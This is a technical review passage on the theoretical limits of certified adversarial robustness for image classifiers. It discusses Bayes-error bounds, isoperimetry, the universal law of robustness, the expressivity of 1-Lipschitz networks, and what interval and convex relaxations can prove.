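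An ε-ball also leaves out many changes that keep the class the same, such as making the whole image much brighter. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the digits, and measured ordinary rather than certified accuracy. Compared with standard training, certified training greatly improved accuracy on some corruptions and reduced it on others. Certified and adversarial training both failed on the brightness corruption. The networks with the highest certified accuracy weren't consistently the best on corrupted digits, and training with ε = 0.3 instead of 0.1 seldom made much difference.

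## Mathematical results on the limits of verified robustness

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has stayed below 42%, and measurements alone can't show whether much better networks exist. Mathematicians have proved several kinds of limits on verified robustness. Some come from the data and hold for every classifier. Others come from properties of the network, such as its size, or from the verification method, which may fail on a network that is robust. A better verifier can remove limits that come from the verification method, but not those that come from the data.

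### Overlapping classes

If some pictures could belong to either of two classes, every classifier gets some of them wrong. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. Zhang and Sun (2024) extend this limit to certified accuracy in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*.

A one-dimensional example shows how requiring robustness adds to the error. Suppose two classes are equally common and each input is a single number. Class A is spread evenly over [0, 3] and class B over [2, 5]. A third of all inputs lie between 2 and 3, where both classes are equally likely, so even the best classifier gets half of those wrong. The Bayes error is therefore 1/6, and the best natural accuracy is 83.3%.

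Now require robustness at ε = 0.25. A classifier that switches from A to B at 2.5 fails on two groups of inputs:

- All inputs between 2.25 and 2.75, because a change of 0.25 can carry them across the switch. These are 1/6 of the total.
- Class B inputs below 2.25 and class A inputs above 2.75, which it misclassifies. These are another 1/12.

This classifier has a robust accuracy of 75%, the highest any classifier can reach. Inputs robustly classified as A must be at least 2ε = 0.5 away from inputs robustly classified as B, which leaves a gap of length 0.5 where no input counts toward robust accuracy. At each point outside the gap, only inputs from one class can count. The inputs span a length of 5, and each class has 1/6 of all inputs per unit of length, so the maximum is (5 − 0.5)/6, or 75%.

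Zhang and Sun's main theorems use a stricter definition, under which the classifier must also be right about every other input that could occur in the ball. In the example, every input within 0.25 of the overlap then fails, and the maximum drops to 58.3%. Because published scores use the ordinary definition, Zhang and Sun also give a formula for it. They blur each class by ε, find the best classifier for the blurred data, and count the blurred inputs that are misclassified or within ε of the classifier's decision boundary. In the example, this gives the correct maximum of 75%.

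However, the formula isn't always a valid upper bound. If class B is moved to [3.6, 6.6], a classifier that switches classes at 3.3 has a robust accuracy of 100%, because every input is at least 0.3 away from the switch. The formula gives 99.25%, because it blurs the inputs by up to ε and then requires room for another change of ε around the blurred inputs. The error is only 0.75 percentage points here, but nobody knows how large it is for images.

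The table shows the results for Moons (a synthetic dataset with two features), FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sun trained the networks with SABR.

| Dataset and ε | Bayes error | Estimated maximum | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons, 0.15 | 8.54% | 85.72% | 84.24% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | 3.1% | 75.0% | 73.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.2% | 67.49% | 60.12% |

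No certified score on CIFAR-10 has passed the supposed maximum of 67.49% so far, but the ordinary CNN-7 in the 2026 competition came close, at 66.04%. Another 658 of the 10,000 test images were unsolved, and if the network is robust on more than 145 of them, its true robust accuracy is already above the maximum. The PGD-trained network in *CTBENCH* resisted AutoAttack on 72.41% of images at the same radius. For the maximum to hold on this test set, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 492 images, which would be surprisingly many.

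The weakest step is probably estimating the class distributions. For the two image datasets, Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which spreads some probability around each known image and adds up the results. In 3,072 dimensions, the estimate depends heavily on how widely the probability is spread, and a wide spread makes the estimated classes overlap even if the real ones don't. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, more than 13 times the 2ε needed here.

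Zhang and Sun reply that real labels are uncertain, since human annotators did not agree on one label for more than a third of CIFAR-10 inputs. This disagreement supports a Bayes error of a few per cent, but not an increase to 33% after changes of two grey levels. Their estimates of the highest achievable accuracy fall as ε grows, as certified accuracy does, but they are not proven limits.

### Distances in high dimensions

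Shafahi and colleagues proved limits that hold even when classes don't overlap. The idea is easiest to see on a high-dimensional sphere, where nearly all of the surface lies close to any region that covers half of it. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, at most about one point in seven million is more than 0.1 away from such a region.

Suppose a classifier assigns class c to no more than half of the sphere. The other classes then cover at least half, so almost every point labelled c is close to a point with a different label. This holds for any shape of boundary because, among all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the smallest area within a given distance of it. This result is called an isoperimetric inequality.

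Pictures lie in a cube, since each value runs from 0 to 1. There, a random picture from class c is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class relative to pure noise, in which every pixel value is independent and evenly spread. For a class that looks like pure noise, U is 1 and the probability at ε = 1 is at least 99.97%. At the usual Lipschitz radius of 36/255, the lower bound is only 0.5% even for such a class.

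This theorem is too loose for natural images, which are very unlike noise. If a class evenly filled half the range of each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values, U would be 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then give a probability above zero only when ε was at least about 18, which is large enough to shift every value by 85 grey levels. Real classes are probably far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The cube theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ perturbations, and a better proof wouldn't strengthen it much, because some regions of the cube come close to its bound.

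The theorem is consistent with classifiers being more robust on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues argue that MNIST has the larger U because its neighbouring pixels are more strongly correlated, which leaves room for more robust classifiers. When they enlarge the digits, U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. But nobody knows U for real images, so the theorem can't predict a robustness score.

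*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real datasets and concluded that it isn't the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews versions of the concentration argument, including some that assume the classifier already makes errors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar inequalities to convolutional networks with random weights, which are very different from networks trained for robustness.

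Having too few training images can also limit robustness. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) cites a 2018 proof that, for data from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, robust learning in the ℓ∞ norm can need at least order √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, where d is the number of input values. This is consistent with the large gap between robustness on training and test images for CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55. But the gap almost vanishes for MNIST, where √d is 28, so dimension alone doesn't predict it.

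### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A classifier that fits its data and changes slowly may need a very large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved this under three assumptions:

- The network's output depends smoothly on its p parameters, which aren't extremely large.
- The inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the inputs.
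- The labels contain some random noise.

If a network with p parameters fits n training examples of dimension d more closely than the noise level, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p). A network therefore needs about nd parameters to fit the data this closely with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, although roughly n parameters are enough to memorise the labels.

The proof starts with random labels of +1 and −1 and a single function chosen independently of the data. If its Lipschitz constant is L, isoperimetry prevents the function from being near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. So for at least one label, the chance that the function matches it on a given input is at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance of fitting all n examples is then about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinct functions, ignoring logarithmic factors,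 so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This bound is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with earlier MNIST experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 values each, so nd is 47 million. Since digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million.

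For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest LipNeXt network has two billion, and certified accuracy was still rising with size. That trend is consistent with the law, but many other explanations would fit it equally well.

With explicit constants, the law is far too loose to predict scores. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to other kinds of data and to networks with several outputs. For the original setting, it gives

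L ≥ (g / 2⁹) × √(nd / (cQ)),

where g is how far the squared error falls below the noise level (at most 1), c describes the isoperimetry, and Q is somewhat larger than p. For CIFAR-10, with c = 1 and ten million parameters, L must be at least 0.008 at most, which is no real restriction. To force L above 1, the network would need fewer than 600 parameters. The theorem also requires n·g² to be at least 2¹² × log(16/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 50,000 images and δ = 1%, g must be at least 0.78, so the labels would have to be mostly noise.

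The law also gives only a minimum size for a robust network. A network larger than that may still not be robust, so the small gains from widening CNN-7 don't contradict the law.

### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

A limit on a network's weights can matter more than the number of weights. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied networks that are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. The standard design limits the sum of the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights to at most 1 and applies an activation function such as ReLU to each neuron separately.

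Suppose such a network must classify pictures of d pixels, each black or white, by whether they contain any white pixel. Any two different pictures are a distance of 1 apart, so a classifier could be robust up to 0.5. An unrestricted ReLU network achieves this by computing the sum of ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all pixels, which is 0 if no pixel exceeds 0.5 and positive otherwise.

The weight limit rules this out. Turning on one pixel in a black picture changes a first-layer neuron by at most the absolute value of its weight for that pixel. Summed over all d pixels, each turned on alone, the changes to any neuron total at most 1, and the same holds in every later layer. The changes in the difference between the two class scores therefore total at most 2, so for at least one pixel the difference changes by at most 2/d. This change must be at least the sum of the margins of the black picture and the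 one with that pixel on, so one of the two pictures has a margin of at most 1/d and a certified radius of at most 1/(2d).

For 784 pixels, the limit is about 0.0006, or a sixth of a grey level. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every task whose answer depends only on the number of white pixels and isn't always the same.

MaxMin activations can overcome the limit only in deep networks. Each layer compares values in pairs, so finding the largest of 784 pixels takes more than ten layers, while earlier MaxMin networks had at most four. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a MaxMin network had a certified accuracy of 2.0%. A PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 34.0%, so the network is fragile as well as hard to certify.

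The ℓ∞-distance network, whose neurons measure the largest difference between their inputs and a stored pattern, reached a certified accuracy of 93.20%, and SortNet, which generalises both designs, reached 93.40%. The theorem predicts the direction of the gap and convincingly explains its size, although these networks also differ in their training. The theorem doesn't apply to the ℓ2 networks with the record ImageNet results.

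Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that randomized smoothing can't give useful ℓ∞ guarantees for radii above order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Ignoring constant factors, this limit is about 4.6 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and 0.7 for ImageNet, which helps explain why smoothing papers mostly report ℓ2 radii.

### What interval and convex bounds can prove

A robust network may exist for a dataset even when a particular verification method cannot prove any network robust on it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, show this with three points on a line, where −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1, but interval arithmetic cannot prove that any ReLU network is robust at all of these radii.

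For such a classifier, the output is 0 at both −1 and 1, where the class changes. The proof goes through the network operation by operation and shows that when two inputs give the same output, the range that interval arithmetic computes for some smaller interval strictly between them includes that output. Here the computed range includes 0, although the true outputs on that interval are all positive.

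The theorem is about the last tiny part of the radius. Define a step that rises from 0 to 1 between z = −0.01 and z = 0.01:

s(z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 50 · ReLU(z + 0.01)).

Interval arithmetic proves that the network f(x) = −1 + 2s(x + 1) − 2s(x − 1) is robust at radius 0.99 around all three points. For x in [−0.99, 0.99], s(x + 1) is 1 and s(x − 1) is 0, so interval arithmetic computes an output of exactly 1. A radius of 0.999 would need a weight of 500 instead of 50, and the required weight grows as the radius approaches 1.

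Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results explain the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. That seems doubtful, because the balls of radius 8/255 around training images from different classes are far from touching. Their other theorem shows that interval arithmetic can't prove a network with one hidden layer robust at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points that are spaced 2 apart and alternate between the classes. For α = 0.5, that is nine points. CNN-7 has more than one hidden layer, so the theorem doesn't explain its scores either.

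Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked the same question about tighter methods. For functions of one variable made of straight pieces, the answer depends on the method:

- Intervals can be exact for any function that only rises or only falls, given the right network.
- Linear bounds and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for any convex function, such as |x|.
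- Relaxations that treat several neurons together can be exact for all of these functions.

With two variables, even the triangle relaxation is not exact for max(x, y). A ReLU network can compute this function as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie in [0, 1], the true maximum is 1. Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2, and the triangle relaxation gives y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computing max(x, y) makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box.

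Branch and bound avoids the problem by splitting on the sign of x − y, which leaves x in one case and y in the other. Baader and colleagues also cite a 2020 theorem that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are as close to exact as desired. None of these results gives a maximum certified accuracy, but they suggest that networks with built-in maxima have an advantage. SortNet's lead at 8/255 fits this. At 2/255, however, its 56.94% is well below the 64.41% that MTL-IBP reached with branch and bound.

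### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) describes how training with loose interval bounds often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter relaxations. Tighter relaxations might be expected to produce better networks because they can be exact for more functions, and they do certify more inputs on networks with standard training.

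Baader and colleagues summarise the explanation as a need for the loss to be continuous and not too sensitive to the weights. Of the relaxations studied, only intervals have both properties. A single neuron shows the problem with continuity. Some linear methods bound the ReLU from below with either r = 0 or r = z, depending on whether the input range extends further below zero or above it. For a range of [−1, 0.99], they use r = 0, which gives a lower bound of 0. For [−1, 1.01], they use r = z, and the lower bound drops to −1. A small change in the network can therefore make the loss jump, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

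*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths jumps in the training loss by averaging it over networks with slightly randomised weights. Of the two methods it tests, PGPE can handle bounds that have no usable gradient, while RGS scales better to larger networks. Both improved training with tight relaxations, so the earlier failures of such training came at least partly from the optimisation rather than the bounds themselves.

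The paradox is also smaller than it first seemed. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned IBP and CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was only 0.9 points lower than IBP's at a perturbation radius of 8/255, and 5 points higher at 2/255.
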